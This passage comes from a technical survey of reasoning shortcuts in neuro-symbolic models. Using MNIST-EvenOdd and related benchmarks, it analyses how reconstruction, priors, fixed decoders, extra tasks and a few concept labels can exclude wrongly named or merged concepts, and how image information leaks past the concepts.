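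The numbers for the last four tasks need more caution because Takemura and colleagues based them on a few synthetic examples they wrote by hand: eight for each driving task, four for CLE4EVR and two for Kandinsky. For the digit tasks, they encoded the arithmetic directly. The driving examples cover the main rules about traffic lights, obstacles and lanes. A full training set would add constraints and could only remove maps, so 5,759 is an upper limit for CLE4EVR. The driving counts reached the cap of 10,000, so the total for the eight examples is unknown, and the full data might allow far fewer than 10,000. The team also cut Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8 to make it tractable. Using fewer concepts tends to lower the count, while using fewer examples tends to raise it, so 3,455 is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

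The last column counts the shortcuts that remain under the one-to-one condition, which Takemura and colleagues adopt because it is natural for classification, where each output should stand for one concept. Their analysis has no decoder, and they do not claim that these are the shortcuts that survive reconstruction. For the digit tasks, the condition corresponds to an idealized form of reconstruction, in which a decoder redraws every digit perfectly from that digit's symbol alone. A decoder that receives all the symbols together can redraw the digits perfectly under a weaker condition.

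MNIST-Half shows how large the gap can be. It uses only the digits 0 to 4, with the training sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums fix 0 and 1, but 2, 3 and 4 can wrongly become either 3, 2 and 3 or 4, 1 and 2. The first wrong solution merges 2 with 4, and the second merges 3 with 1, so the one-to-one condition eliminates both. Reconstructing whole pairs is a weaker test. Because the four training pairs have different sums, any map that gets the labels right gives them different pairs of symbols, and a decoder that receives both symbols can reconstruct all four. If training includes each pair in only one order, perfect reconstruction therefore eliminates neither wrong solution. If it includes both orders, reconstruction eliminates the first, because (2,4) and (4,2) both become (3,3), but not the second. The table's count of zero wrong solutions thus becomes two with one order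 and one with both.

### Decoding each digit from its own symbol

The distinction affects how one should build the decoder. In their experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, Marconato and colleagues applied the same encoder to each digit separately and joined the two outputs, but they used a single decoder that reconstructed the whole two-digit image from 40 numbers. This decoder received both digits' symbols at once, so it could use one symbol to work out which digit the other stood for when that was ambiguous. Even if such a model reached zero reconstruction loss on the training pairs, it could still have learned any of the four maps above.

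The alternative is to decode each digit separately, from its own symbol and style variables. For the map that merges 0 and 8, the only symbol the decoder receives is "4", which could stand for either digit. If all 16 training pairs are equally common, a "4" stands for 8 two-thirds of the time and for 0 one-third of the time, because 8 occurs in twice as many pairs.

We can compute what this costs using the conditional entropy from the previous section. Write G₁ and G₂ for the true digits in a random training pair, C₁ and C₂ for their symbols, and H for conditional entropy in natural units. With the best possible decoder, the concept term of the penalty is

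H(G₁,G₂ | C₁,C₂) for a joint decoder, and

H(G₁ | C₁) + H(G₂ | C₂) for separate decoders.

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because knowing the partner's symbol cannot increase uncertainty. For the map that merges 0 and 8, the joint decoder's term is 0. With separate decoders, the uncertainty about a "4" is −⅓ log ⅓ − ⅔ log ⅔, or about 0.64. A pair contains 0.375 such symbols on average, so the term is about 0.24 per pair. The same calculation applies to the map that merges 3 and 5.

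A separate decoder for each digit, or one decoder applied to each digit in turn, thus reduces the 36 maps to two, whereas a joint decoder leaves four. The two extra maps are merging shortcuts, and trained models seem prone to merging. Bortolotti and colleagues found that models trained on the parity of a sum of two digits tended to collapse digits together, and interpreted this as a hint of a bias towards simple solutions. On MNIST-EvenOdd itself, some models used only three symbols for all ten digits.

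So a designer who processes each object separately in the encoder should do the same in the decoder. This is easy for two digits side by side, since each has its own half of the image. The style variables for each digit must also exclude the other digit's symbol, because the decoder could use it there too. Separate decoding has no effect on the swap, because a decoder that receives only "5" can learn to draw a 0 every time.

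## Why permuted concepts survive, and what would exclude them

In MNIST-EvenOdd, the swap d → d + 5 (mod 10) survives whether the decoder handles the digits jointly or separately. A short proof shows that a learned decoder cannot exclude a permutation that preserves the training labels. The proof has four premises, about the decoder, the prior, the training labels and the lack of concept annotations, and changing any one of them can reveal the correct concept names.

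### Renaming the concepts

Let π be a permutation of the concept vectors, meaning a one-to-one map from the set of vectors to itself. Start with any trained model and build a renamed copy. Wherever the original encoder outputs c, the renamed encoder outputs π(c). The renamed decoder undoes π and then draws what the original decoder would have drawn. In symbols,

p′(π(c)|x) = p(c|x) and p′(x|π(c),z) = p(x|c,z).

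Every code in the renamed model corresponds to one code in the original, with the same probability and the same drawing. The reconstruction penalty is therefore the same:

R′(x) = −Σ_c p′(π(c)|x) E_z[log p′(x|π(c),z)] = −Σ_c p(c|x) E_z[log p(x|c,z)] = R(x).

Where the original model predicts the label β(c), the renamed model predicts β(π(c)). If the original extracts the correct concepts, the renamed model gets every training label right exactly when

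β(π(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

A variational model's loss also includes a term that keeps the encoder's output close to a fixed distribution, the prior. For the concepts, this term is Σ_c p(c|x) log [p(c|x)/p(c)], where p(c) is the prior probability of c. Renaming replaces p(c) with p(π(c)), so the term stays the same if the prior gives c and π(c) equal probability. A uniform prior does this for every π.

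When both conditions hold, the two models have the same total loss. A penalty on large weights is also the same for both if the encoder has one output unit for each digit, because renaming the digits then only changes the order of these units and of the matching inputs to the decoder.

The condition on labels covers only the training data. Every training pair in MNIST-EvenOdd has one digit from 0 to 4 and one from 5 to 9. The swap adds 5 to the small digit and subtracts 5 from the large one, which leaves the sum unchanged. The swap does not preserve sums in general. It turns 0 + 1 into 5 + 6, so the model predicts 11 instead of 1, but 0 and 1 never appear together in training.

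In some tasks, we can calculate how often training will assign the wrong names to concepts. In MNIST-XOR, flipping both bits never changes the label. If the initial weights are independent draws from the same distribution, every training run therefore has an equally likely counterpart that ends with the opposite names. A model that applies one network to both bits and reaches a deterministic optimum thus has a 50% chance of naming the bits correctly. This argument doesn't extend to the swap in MNIST-EvenOdd. There the losses are equal at the two optima but can differ on the way to them, so we need experiments to find out how often training reaches each one.

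Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for models that learn from inputs alone, without labels or rules. They assumed that several independent continuous factors, such as an object's position and size, generate each input. One can always replace these factors with mixtures of them that have the same distribution, and change the generator so that it still produces the same inputs. For example, if two factors follow bell curves of equal width, rotating their plane by 45 degrees gives two new factors that each depend equally on both old ones. No method that uses only inputs can therefore identify the real factors.

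Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team could not identify the good models without ground-truth labels. Their theorem still allows a method to succeed if its built-in assumptions happen to match the data. The same is true for discrete concepts, where such assumptions can enter through any of the four premises.

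### Values, positions and whole vectors

Some permutations scramble the concepts much more than others. A model can rename values, for example by writing "5" for every 0 and "0" for every 5. It can reorder positions, reporting the right-hand digit first. It can also scramble whole vectors, as in the parity map that exchanges only 000 and 011. Renaming individual bits or reordering positions could not produce that map.

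Bortolotti and colleagues use this distinction to define success for models that learn their own rules. Such a model has the intended concepts if reordering their positions and renaming each concept's values makes them match the true ones, and if its learned rules undo these changes. Fixed rules cannot adapt, so a model that has them and learns reordered or renamed concepts has still learned a shortcut, though one that is easy to repair.

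In three-bit parity, only 24 of the 576 maps that survive both losses simply reorder and flip bits, and these include the correct map. There are six ways to order the three bits. Flipping bits preserves parity only if the number of flips is even, so there are four choices, which are to flip none or any two of the three. This gives 6 × 4 = 24 maps. The other 552 rearrange whole vectors in ways that reordering and flipping bits cannot reproduce.

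This affects how many annotations it takes to find the right map. If all 576 maps are possible, it takes six annotated vectors. If the extractor were known only to reorder and flip bits, three would be enough, because the output for 000 shows which bits are flipped, and the outputs for 001 and 010 show where two of the bits went. With ten bits, the first case takes 1,022 annotated vectors and the second takes five. The all-zero vector again shows the flips. Four more vectors can give each of the ten positions its own pattern of zeros and ones, which identifies that position in the output. A factorized extractor is even more limited, because it cannot reorder the objects or scramble combinations of them.

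### Testing two values at a time

One possible test for permuting shortcuts is to exchange two concept values at a time and check whether the rules still hold. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* proves that it is necessary for every such exchange to break the rules if the intended map is the only valid one-to-one map. An exchange that preserved the rules would produce another valid map.

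But the test is not sufficient, as Takemura and colleagues show with a small counterexample. Three network outputs n₀, n₁ and n₂ should have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the rules are

n₁ ≡ n₀ + 1 (mod 3) and n₂ ≡ n₁ + 1 (mod 3).

Exchanging 0 and 1 gives (1,0,2), which breaks the first rule, and the other two exchanges fail as well. But (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) satisfy both rules. These two shortcuts rotate all three values, so a test that only exchanges pairs misses them.

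MNIST-EvenOdd is also a counterexample. Its only one-to-one shortcut changes all ten digits together. No swap of just two digits preserves all the training sums, so testing all 45 pairs would not reveal the shortcut.

A reliable check has to consider every possible map. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. No known method is fast in every case. This is not a serious obstacle for current benchmarks, since their solver took about half a second or less on each of the eight rsbench tasks, including those where it stopped at the cap.

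### Decoders with fixed meanings

The renaming proof requires a decoder that can adapt to the new names. If the designer instead fixed the decoder before training, so that "5" always produced a picture of a 5, a model that swaps 0 and 5 would redraw every 0 as a 5 and have a large reconstruction loss.

*Deep Reasoning Networks* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2019) uses a fixed decoder to separate overlapping Sudokus. Each input superimposes two handwritten 4-by-4 grids, one with the digits 1 to 4 and the other with 5 to 8. The rules forbid repeating a digit in any row, column or box of the same grid. These rules don't determine which digit is which, because renaming the digits of a valid Sudoku always gives another valid one. There are 4! × 4! = 576 such renamings that keep each digit within its group.

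The names came from the decoder, a network already trained to draw a requested digit in a given style. For each cell, the encoder proposes two digits and their styles, the decoder draws them, and the loss compares the combined drawing with the input. Other loss terms push the encoder to choose one definite digit per grid in each cell and not to repeat digits within a row, column or box. On 10,000 pairs of Sudokus, the model identified 99.99 percent of the digits, and rerunning it on the unsolved puzzles raised this to 100 percent. Without the Sudoku rules, it identified 90.43 percent of the digits and got only 20.06 percent of the puzzle pairs entirely right. So the decoder was enough to name most digits, and the rules resolved the ambiguous ones.

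Chen and colleagues call this method unsupervised, and the model learned without labels for the Sudoku images. However, a network that draws digits on request has to learn what each digit looks like from labeled examples, so the labels are needed to train the decoder instead of the encoder.

Their second application avoids this drawback because the meanings come from physics. Materials scientists identify the crystal structures in a sample by the peaks in its X-ray diffraction pattern, and a sample often contains several structures. A reference library lists the ideal peaks for each known structure. The decoder places peaks at the listed positions, while continuous variables adjust their width, height and exact location. On a synthetic dataset with known answers, the model recovered the correct structures almost exactly. On 353 real measurements of oxides of bismuth, copper and vanadium,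 whose structure map had been unknown, experts checked and approved the model's solution. An earlier method, which learned its own patterns by factorizing the data, produced no patterns that matched the library.

A fixed decoder can also work without any rules. *Deep Unsupervised Drum Transcription* (Choi and Cho, 2019) trained a network to write down which drums play when, using 249 hours of recordings without transcriptions. A synthesizer with known sounds for 11 drum components turned the network's transcription back into audio, and training reduced the difference from the original recording. On a collection it had not trained on, the network reached an average F1 score of 0.869 for kick drum, snare drum and hi-hat, where 1 means no missed or false notes. It outperformed nine of the ten systems in the comparison, several of which had learned from annotated transcriptions.

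A fixed decoder can distinguish two names only if the real input resembles its output for the right name more than its output for the wrong name, or for some combination of wrong names. In drum recordings, the kick drum was the easiest to recognize because it has a low frequency range to itself. Snare and hi-hat overlap in frequency and vary between drum kits, and the network often confused them. In a preliminary experiment, it rebuilt the lingering part of snare sounds from tom-toms and hi-hats, which led Choi and Cho to compare mainly the onsets of sounds.

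### Known frequencies

The proof also requires a prior that treats c and π(c) alike. If the designer knows how common the concepts are, a prior with these frequencies can penalize a renaming. For the average over the data, the penalty is

Σ_g p(g) log [p(g)/p(π(g))].

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the renaming preserves all the frequencies.

Suppose the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and 30 percent of scenes have only a red light and 5 percent only a pedestrian. Swapping the two names adds 0.25 × log 6, or about 0.45, to the average loss. If the shares were 12 and 10 percent, the swap would add less than 0.004, which training could easily miss. The prior term would also fall if the extractor output only a red light, the most common case, for every stopping situation. The reconstruction penalty has to outweigh this unwanted incentive to merge the two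 concepts.

In MNIST-EvenOdd, even exact frequencies may not help. If all 16 training pairs are equally common, the digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 each appear half as often as the other six. The swap exchanges 0 with 5, 2 with 7, and the more common digits among themselves, so it preserves the frequency of every digit. It also turns each training pair into another training pair, such as (0,6) into (5,1), so a prior that specified the exact probability of every pair would not exclude it. Such a prior would help only if the data were less balanced, for example if (0,6) were more common than (5,1).

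Natural language is far less symmetric. In *Learning to Read by Spelling*, Gupta, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2018) trained a network to read images of text lines without labels, using only the images and a separate collection of unrelated English text. A second network tried to distinguish the first network's output from real English, and the first learned to produce text that the second could not distinguish. They compare naming the letters to breaking a substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another. Only about 13,000 of the roughly 8 billion possible seven-letter strings are valid English words, so a wrong assignment of letters quickly produces nonsense.

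The model read about 99 percent of characters correctly on synthetic images and 96.2 percent on a scanned book. It tended to learn frequent letters first, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between a letter's frequency and how early the model learned it. Gupta and colleagues considered requiring that the image be rebuilt from the letters, but decided against it because text does not determine the font, color or background. To make the output depend on the image, they instead let the model see only two or three characters at a time, so it could produce valid words and sentences only by reading the characters.

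### Additional rules and tasks

A permutation that preserves the labels of one task may violate those of another. The survey by Marconato and colleagues illustrates this with two training sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. There are 60 ways to map the digits that satisfy both sums, but only 15 remain if the model must also predict whether the first digit is greater than the second. One of these sends 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 1, 4, 3 and 6. Reconstruction could not exclude this map either, because it keeps all four digits distinct.

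The survey recommends adding multiplication instead and incorrectly states that only the intended map then remains. The sum and product of two numbers determine the numbers but not their order: 5 and 4 give the same results as 4 and 5. A model can therefore swap 4 with 5, swap 2 with 3, or do both, and still predict every sum and product correctly. Adding the comparison as a third task removes these three permuting shortcuts.

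In MNIST-EvenOdd, by contrast, products are enough. The pairs 0 + 6 and 4 + 6 share the digit 6, so knowing both pairs up to order determines that the image of a 6 means 6. The other even digits then follow, and the same reasoning settles the odd ones. One additional sum can also be enough. Labels alone allow 36 maps, and adding 0 + 1 = 1 eliminates all but the correct one. Adding 4 + 9 = 13 instead leaves six maps, including the swap. To exclude the swap, the new pair must contain two digits below 5 or two digits above 4.

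For the driving task, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that red and green lights cannot occur together. If pedestrians sometimes cross at a green light in the training data, an extractor that labels pedestrians as red lights will output red and green together and violate the rule. This works only if someone can find a suitable rule that is also true. For plain addition, no rule can be added, because any change would make it a different operation.

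### Labeling a few concepts

The last premise is that nobody has labeled any concepts. Takemura and colleagues give bounds on how many labels it takes to identify the intended map when there are k shortcuts and each output has r possible values. Each label can take at most r values, so the worst case requires at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up. Labeling every output on which the valid maps disagree is always enough.

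In one of their examples, four outputs take the values 0 to 3, each exactly once, with n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. Eight maps satisfy these rules, so the lower bound is two labels. Two are also enough, because labeling n₀ as 0 forces n₃ to be 3, and labeling n₁ as 1 then forces n₂ to be 2.

The following table shows how many maps remain in MNIST-EvenOdd after labeling a single digit, under the different conditions from the earlier enumeration.

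| What the model must satisfy | Maps without labels | Maps after labeling a 4 | Maps after labeling a 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct training sums | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct sums, different codes for different pairs | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct sums, different symbols for different digits | 2 | 1 | 1 |

These counts assume that the extractor treats all images of a digit alike, so that labeling one 4 determines the name of every 4. With a decoder for each digit, labeling any digit is enough to identify the correct map, because the swap gets every digit wrong. With a joint decoder, labeling any even digit excludes all three wrong maps, but labeling a 9 does not exclude the map that merges 0 and 8, because that map names all the odd digits correctly.

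Takemura and colleagues suggest labeling the output for which the remaining maps give the largest number of different answers. That rule cannot choose between 4 and 9 here, because the four maps give three different answers for every digit. A designer who already knows the intended names can do better by labeling the digit that the fewest wrong maps map correctly.

Harder tasks may need many more labels. Takemura and colleagues tested a procedure that repeatedly finds a shortcut and fixes one output that the shortcut gets wrong. Each fix has the same effect as a label. MNIST-EvenOdd without a decoder needed two fixes, one for the even and one for the odd digits. For the driving task BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix all 21 outputs. Fewer fixes might be enough with the full training data instead of the eight handwritten examples.

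### Renaming after training

One can let the model choose its own symbols during training and name them afterwards. The usual method is to count how often each learned symbol coincides with each true concept in a small annotated set. The Hungarian matching algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the most agreement. Bortolotti and colleagues note that this recovers the names exactly if every learned concept corresponds to a single true one, and that otherwise recovery can be arbitrarily difficult.

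The swap in MNIST-EvenOdd is an ideal case. The matching pairs "5" with 0, "6" with 1, and so on. After renaming, the model still gets all the training sums right and now also gets 0 + 1 right.

Renaming a merging shortcut can make the model worse. For example, one map merges 0 and 8 into "4". Since 8 is twice as common in training as 0, the best single name for this symbol is 8. Before renaming, the model encoded 0 and 6 as "4" and "2" and correctly predicted 6. After renaming, the same pair becomes 8 and 6, and the model predicts 14. If all 16 training pairs are equally common, renaming reduces accuracy on training sums from 100 to 87.5 percent.

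Scrambled vectors cause a different problem. If a parity model exchanges 000 and 011, the second and third bits are still right in six of the eight cases, so matching the bits one by one pairs each bit with itself. Correcting the two exchanged vectors requires renaming whole vectors.

### Clustering first and naming later

A system can also name its symbols without annotations. It first sorts unlabeled images into groups, then uses the task to work out what each group means. Visual Sudoku is a good test for this approach. The input is a 9-by-9 grid of handwritten digits with a 0 in each empty cell, and the output is the completed grid. Most work on this task uses SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples, so the model has to discover the rules of Sudoku as well as the digits.

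*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023), which Oscar Chang and three co-authors first presented in 2020, describes the original experiment. After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3 percent of test puzzles when it received the digits as symbols and 63.2 percent when it received them as images. But the training labels contained the complete grid, including the digits in the images, so the network could learn to read digits directly from the labels. When researchers removed the labels for the given cells, SATNet solved no puzzles.

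*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) solved this harder version, in which labels cover only the cells the model has to fill in. It first used InfoGAN, a generative network that learns to produce images from a few interpretable variables, to sort the handwritten digits into nine groups without any labels, with about 95 percent accuracy. It then trained a smaller classifier to reproduce the groups. At this point, the classifier could tell the digits apart but had arbitrary names for them, so 9! = 362,880 assignments of names were possible.

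To find which symbol stood for which digit, Topan and colleagues trained SATNet with a loss that ignores names. For each of the nine symbols, the loss compares the cells where the model predicts that symbol with the cells where the label contains each digit, and uses the best match. The loss is lowest when the predictions agree with the labels up to a renaming. The model got only 22.3 percent of cells right at this stage, but that was enough to match the symbols to the digits. They then fixed the names and finished training with an ordinary loss. The final system solved 64.8 percent of the puzzles, compared with 66.5 percent for SATNet with all the labels.

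The rules of Sudoku are the same for all digits, so the information that determines the digits' names comes from the labels, which state the digits in the empty cells. If the model exchanges the names of 3 and 7 in the given cells, they are also exchanged in the completed grid, which then no longer agrees with the label. The overlapping Sudokus of Chen and colleagues had no such labels, so the names had to come from the decoder.

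The method failed when fewer than about 88 percent of the digits were in the right group, and four out of ten InfoGAN runs fell short of the accuracy it needed. Topan and colleagues suggest allowing more groups than digits, so that several groups could share a name. This would help if crossed and uncrossed 7s ended up in separate groups, but not if one group contained both 4s and 9s.

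## When image information bypasses the concepts

Permuting shortcuts survive because the decoder can adapt to any set of distinct symbols. Merging shortcuts can survive too, if information about the digit reaches the decoder through the style variables z or through small differences in the concept probabilities. Proposition 6 rules this out only by assuming that the model keeps concepts and style separate, which the reconstruction penalty does not enforce.

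### Room in the style variables

Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats, the unit used for the losses. A single style variable, stored as a 32-bit real number, has room for more than nine times as many bits. In the MNIST-EvenOdd decoder of Marconato and colleagues, 20 of the 40 inputs are for concepts and the other 20 are for style.

If the extractor outputs "4" for both 2s and 5s, the encoder can set one style variable to −1 for every 2 and to +1 for every 5. This makes the merging shortcut an optimum of both losses again. In the extreme case, z describes the whole image and the decoder ignores c. Reconstruction then no longer constrains the concepts, and the number of deterministic optima for the parity task rises from 576 back to 65,536.

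A variational autoencoder penalizes this through its second loss term, the KL divergence of z from a fixed bell curve, which grows as the noise in z shrinks. *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations* (Dupont, 2018) shows that this term is, on average, at least as large as the information z carries about the image. But one noisy variable is still enough to encode the digit. For example, the encoder can give each digit its own value, spaced 0.35 apart from −1.57 to 1.57, with noise of standard deviation 0.058. A decoder that picks the nearest value then errs about once in 400 images, and the KL term is 2.85 nats, not far above the minimum of 2.30.

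The table compares four models that read single digits, with each digit equally common. Both columns are averages in nats per image, excluding whatever the handwriting adds.

| Concepts | Style variables | Extra reconstruction loss | Extra KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Handwriting only | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 merged | Handwriting only | 0.14 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 merged | Handwriting, and whether a "4" is a 2 or a 5 | 0 | at least 0.14 |
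| Correct | Handwriting and the digit | 0 | at least 2.30 |

The penalty in Proposition 6 includes only the reconstruction term, which is zero for three of the four models. With the KL term added, the intended model has the lowest penalty, but it can be only 0.14 nats lower than that of the merged models.

### Discrete codes, ignored and rescued

Experiments show that models trained on images alone readily use a continuous code and ignore a discrete one. Dupont gave a variational autoencoder ten continuous variables and one discrete variable with ten values, hoping that the discrete one would represent the digit. Under the ordinary loss, the models ignored the discrete variable. *VMI-VAE* (2020) likewise reports that changing the discrete code of a similar model had no effect on the images.

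The loss gives little incentive to encode the digit in the discrete code rather than in z. A discrete code that commits to one of ten values adds log 10 = 2.30 nats to the KL term, while one that stays uniform adds nothing. Encoding the digit in z adds at least 2.30 nats. If z reaches that minimum, the two channels add the same amount, and training settles on whichever is easier to learn.

Dupont first tried different weights on the two KL terms. Depending on the weights, the models either still ignored the discrete code or used it for continuous properties. What worked was a separate target for each channel:

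reconstruction loss + γ |KL_z − C_z| + γ |KL_c − C_c|.

Here KL_z and KL_c are the two KL terms, C_z and C_c are their target amounts of information, and a large γ keeps them close to those targets. For MNIST, C_z rose gradually from 0 to 5 nats, and C_c rose to its maximum of log 10. The discrete code then identified the digit in 88.7 percent of test images, although training used no labels. Results still varied with the random starting point, and the model sometimes confused 5s and 8s.

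Such a cap would help less against merging than one might hope, because telling 2s from 5s under a shared symbol takes only 0.14 nats on average, under 3 percent of a 5-nat budget. Dupont found that digit type was the first property the model encoded as capacity grew, probably because it reduces the reconstruction error most. If the concepts leave out part of the digit's identity, a capped z may therefore encode that part before slant or width. A much tighter cap would keep it out of z only by removing handwriting detail as well.

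Rudravaram, Ramadass and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in *Unsupervised learning of acquisition variability in structural connectomes*. They studied maps of brain connections from 7,416 people, scanned under 25 combinations of scanner and protocol, and wanted a discrete code to recover those combinations without labels. Dupont's method found reasonable clusters with a continuous target of 50, but previously distinct clusters merged at 500 and 2,000.

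To fix this, they multiplied the encoder's mean and log-variance for z by a factor λ that rose from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000 of 35,000 training steps. At λ = 0, z is pure noise, so the decoder can get information about the input only from the discrete code. After training, the clusters matched the true combinations with an adjusted Rand index of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was significantly better than the alternatives, including one that applied λ only in the loss. The warm-up's length mattered little until it took up most of the training.

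A warm-up only helps the discrete code early in training. Once λ reaches 1, z is as unrestricted as it would be without the warm-up, and a model that has already merged two digits in the discrete code can use z to tell them apart. These models also had no label loss. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the label loss keeps the concepts informative about the label, so the symbols would still produce correct sums even if the decoder ignored them and used only z. This would make the problem harder to notice.

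### Leakage through soft concepts

Even without z, image information could bypass the concepts. In the reconstruction penalty, the decoder receives a symbol drawn from p(c|x). A decoder that receives the ten probabilities themselves is easier to train, because gradients can flow through them, but those probabilities can carry more information than the symbol.

Suppose the extractor gives "4" a probability of 0.999 for every 2 and 0.998 for every 5. The label loss, −log p, is nearly the same for both, at 0.001 for the 2s and 0.002 for the 5s. But a decoder that receives these probabilities can multiply the gap between them by 1,000 and reconstruct the right digit every time. A symbol sampled from them would almost always be "4", and would convey about 0.0001 of the one bit needed to tell the digits apart.

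Researchers have seen this problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict annotated concepts and then use a second network to predict the label from them. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained one to recognize two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on MNIST images that included neither digit. They then froze this part and trained a second network to predict from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The correct answer for both concepts was always "no", so accuracy should have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent. A concept's probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", and that distance partly depends on which digit the image shows.

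*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that soft concepts ĉ add about the label once the hard concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ, c).

An accuracy of 69 percent on two equally common labels implies that at least 0.11 bits of information about the label y bypass the concepts. For reconstruction, the relevant quantity is the information about the digit g instead of y. In the example with 0.999 and 0.998, this is one full bit for every image of a 2 or a 5.

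Leakage can continue even when the extra information has somewhere else to go, although preventing leakage is part of the reason for having style variables. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that is true when at least two of them are true. A model with outputs for only two of the concepts should have reached an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it reached 0.999 by encoding the third concept in those two outputs. When the team added a free output for the missing concept, that output did not reliably learn it, and the concepts remained mixed.

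*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses information theory to describe the goal that a representation should keep all the information about its concept (sufficiency) and nothing else (minimality). Reconstruction encourages sufficiency but works against minimality, because any detail of the image helps the decoder wherever it is stored. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) extends the analysis to side channels that bypass the concepts and may carry information about both the concepts and the label.

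Image information can also bypass the concepts when a neuro-symbolic predictor produces its label. In Marconato and colleagues' version of the Semantic Loss, a small network predicts the sum from the extractor's raw scores, before they become probabilities or symbols, so the network's label accuracy is weak evidence about the symbols.

### Hidden signals in translated images

Image translation networks can hide information for a decoder in the images they produce. CycleGAN learns to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again from unmatched examples of each. One part of its loss requires the maps to look real, and another requires the original photograph to be recoverable from the map. Many photographs correspond to one map, just as many images correspond to one symbol, so an ordinary map can't contain enough detail to recover the photograph.

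Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the reconstructed photographs contained detail that was not visible in the map. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly, although the map showed plain gray there. The network had stored the detail in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Adding noise too weak to see, with a standard deviation of 3/256 of the brightness range, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the signal.

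Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel for the leftover detail, so that the network would be less likely to hide it. Style variables similarly carry the detail that concepts leave out, but the experiment with the free output gives reason to doubt that they are enough to prevent hiding. Others tried to disrupt the hidden signal directly. According to *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021), flipping, shifting and recoloring images did not stop the hiding. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the images lost much of their fine detail.

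### Drawing symbols

For concepts, the equivalent of noise is to draw a symbol. The difficulty is that a draw has no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax method, which Dupont used, replaces it with a smooth approximation:

y_k = exp((log p_k + u_k)/τ) / Σ_i exp((log p_i + u_i)/τ).

Here p_k is the probability of symbol k, u_k is noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. The largest entry of y is the one for symbol k with probability exactly p_k. As τ approaches 0, the largest entry approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

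At higher temperatures, y still leaks information about the image. For example, an extractor with two symbols might give "4" a probability of 0.9 for 2s and 0.999 for 5s. The best possible decoder can then tell the two digits apart 55 percent of the time from a true draw, barely better than guessing, but 91 percent of the time from the smooth sample. The temperature doesn't affect the 91 percent figure in theory, but it does in practice because the decoder has to read the answer from the smaller entry of y, which is around 0.01 at τ = 1 and around 10⁻²⁰ at τ = 0.1.

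The straight-through method closes the gap by giving the decoder only the symbol with the largest entry. Gradients are still computed as if the decoder had received the smooth sample, so they are only approximate and can make training less stable.

Drawing symbols limits how much information the concepts can carry, but not which information, and it doesn't limit what z carries. One digit symbol holds at most 3.32 bits. The 21 yes-or-no concepts of the driving task BDD-OIA could hold up to 21 bits, and a network could use some of them to encode the scene's appearance wherever the rules allow a concept more than one value. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about MNIST images.

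### Making the decoder use the concepts

InfoGAN, the method that Topan and colleagues used to group digits for Sudoku, addresses the ignored code directly. The generator makes an image x′ from a random c and z, and a second network q tries to recover c from the image. Training maximizes

E[log q(c|x′)] + H(c),

which is a lower bound on the information that x′ contains about c. The maximum for ten equally common symbols is 2.30 nats. A decoder that ignores c scores zero at best. When *VMI-VAE* added a term of this kind to its autoencoder, changing the discrete code changed the class of the image.

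This term guarantees only that c has some recoverable effect. A decoder could satisfy it by putting a faint mark in the corner for each symbol while still taking the digit from z, much as CycleGAN hides its signal. Dupont also reports that InfoGAN is less stable to train than a variational autoencoder.

A stricter approach exchanges parts of the code between images. In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó, Hu and colleagues (2017) used pairs of images known to share one factor, such as the same type of car from two angles. With digits, x₁ and x₂ could be two images of a 2, and the decoder would have to rebuild x₁ from the z of x₁ and the concept part of x₂'s code. Szabó and colleagues found that this can fail when the code is large. Because z still comes from x₁, it can contain the whole image. If both images already produce the same hard symbol, the exchange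 changes nothing.

So they added a third, unrelated image x₃. The decoder combines the z of x₃ with the concept part of x₁, and a discriminator network classifies whether the result could be a genuine partner for x₁. Since x₃ contains no information about the digit in x₁, the decoder has to get the digit from the concept. If "4" stands for both 2s and 5s, the decoder has no information about which to draw, and the discriminator can detect the mismatches however large z is. The method requires adversarial training and pairs of images that show the same digit. Such pairs are a form of concept annotation, although nobody has to name the digit.

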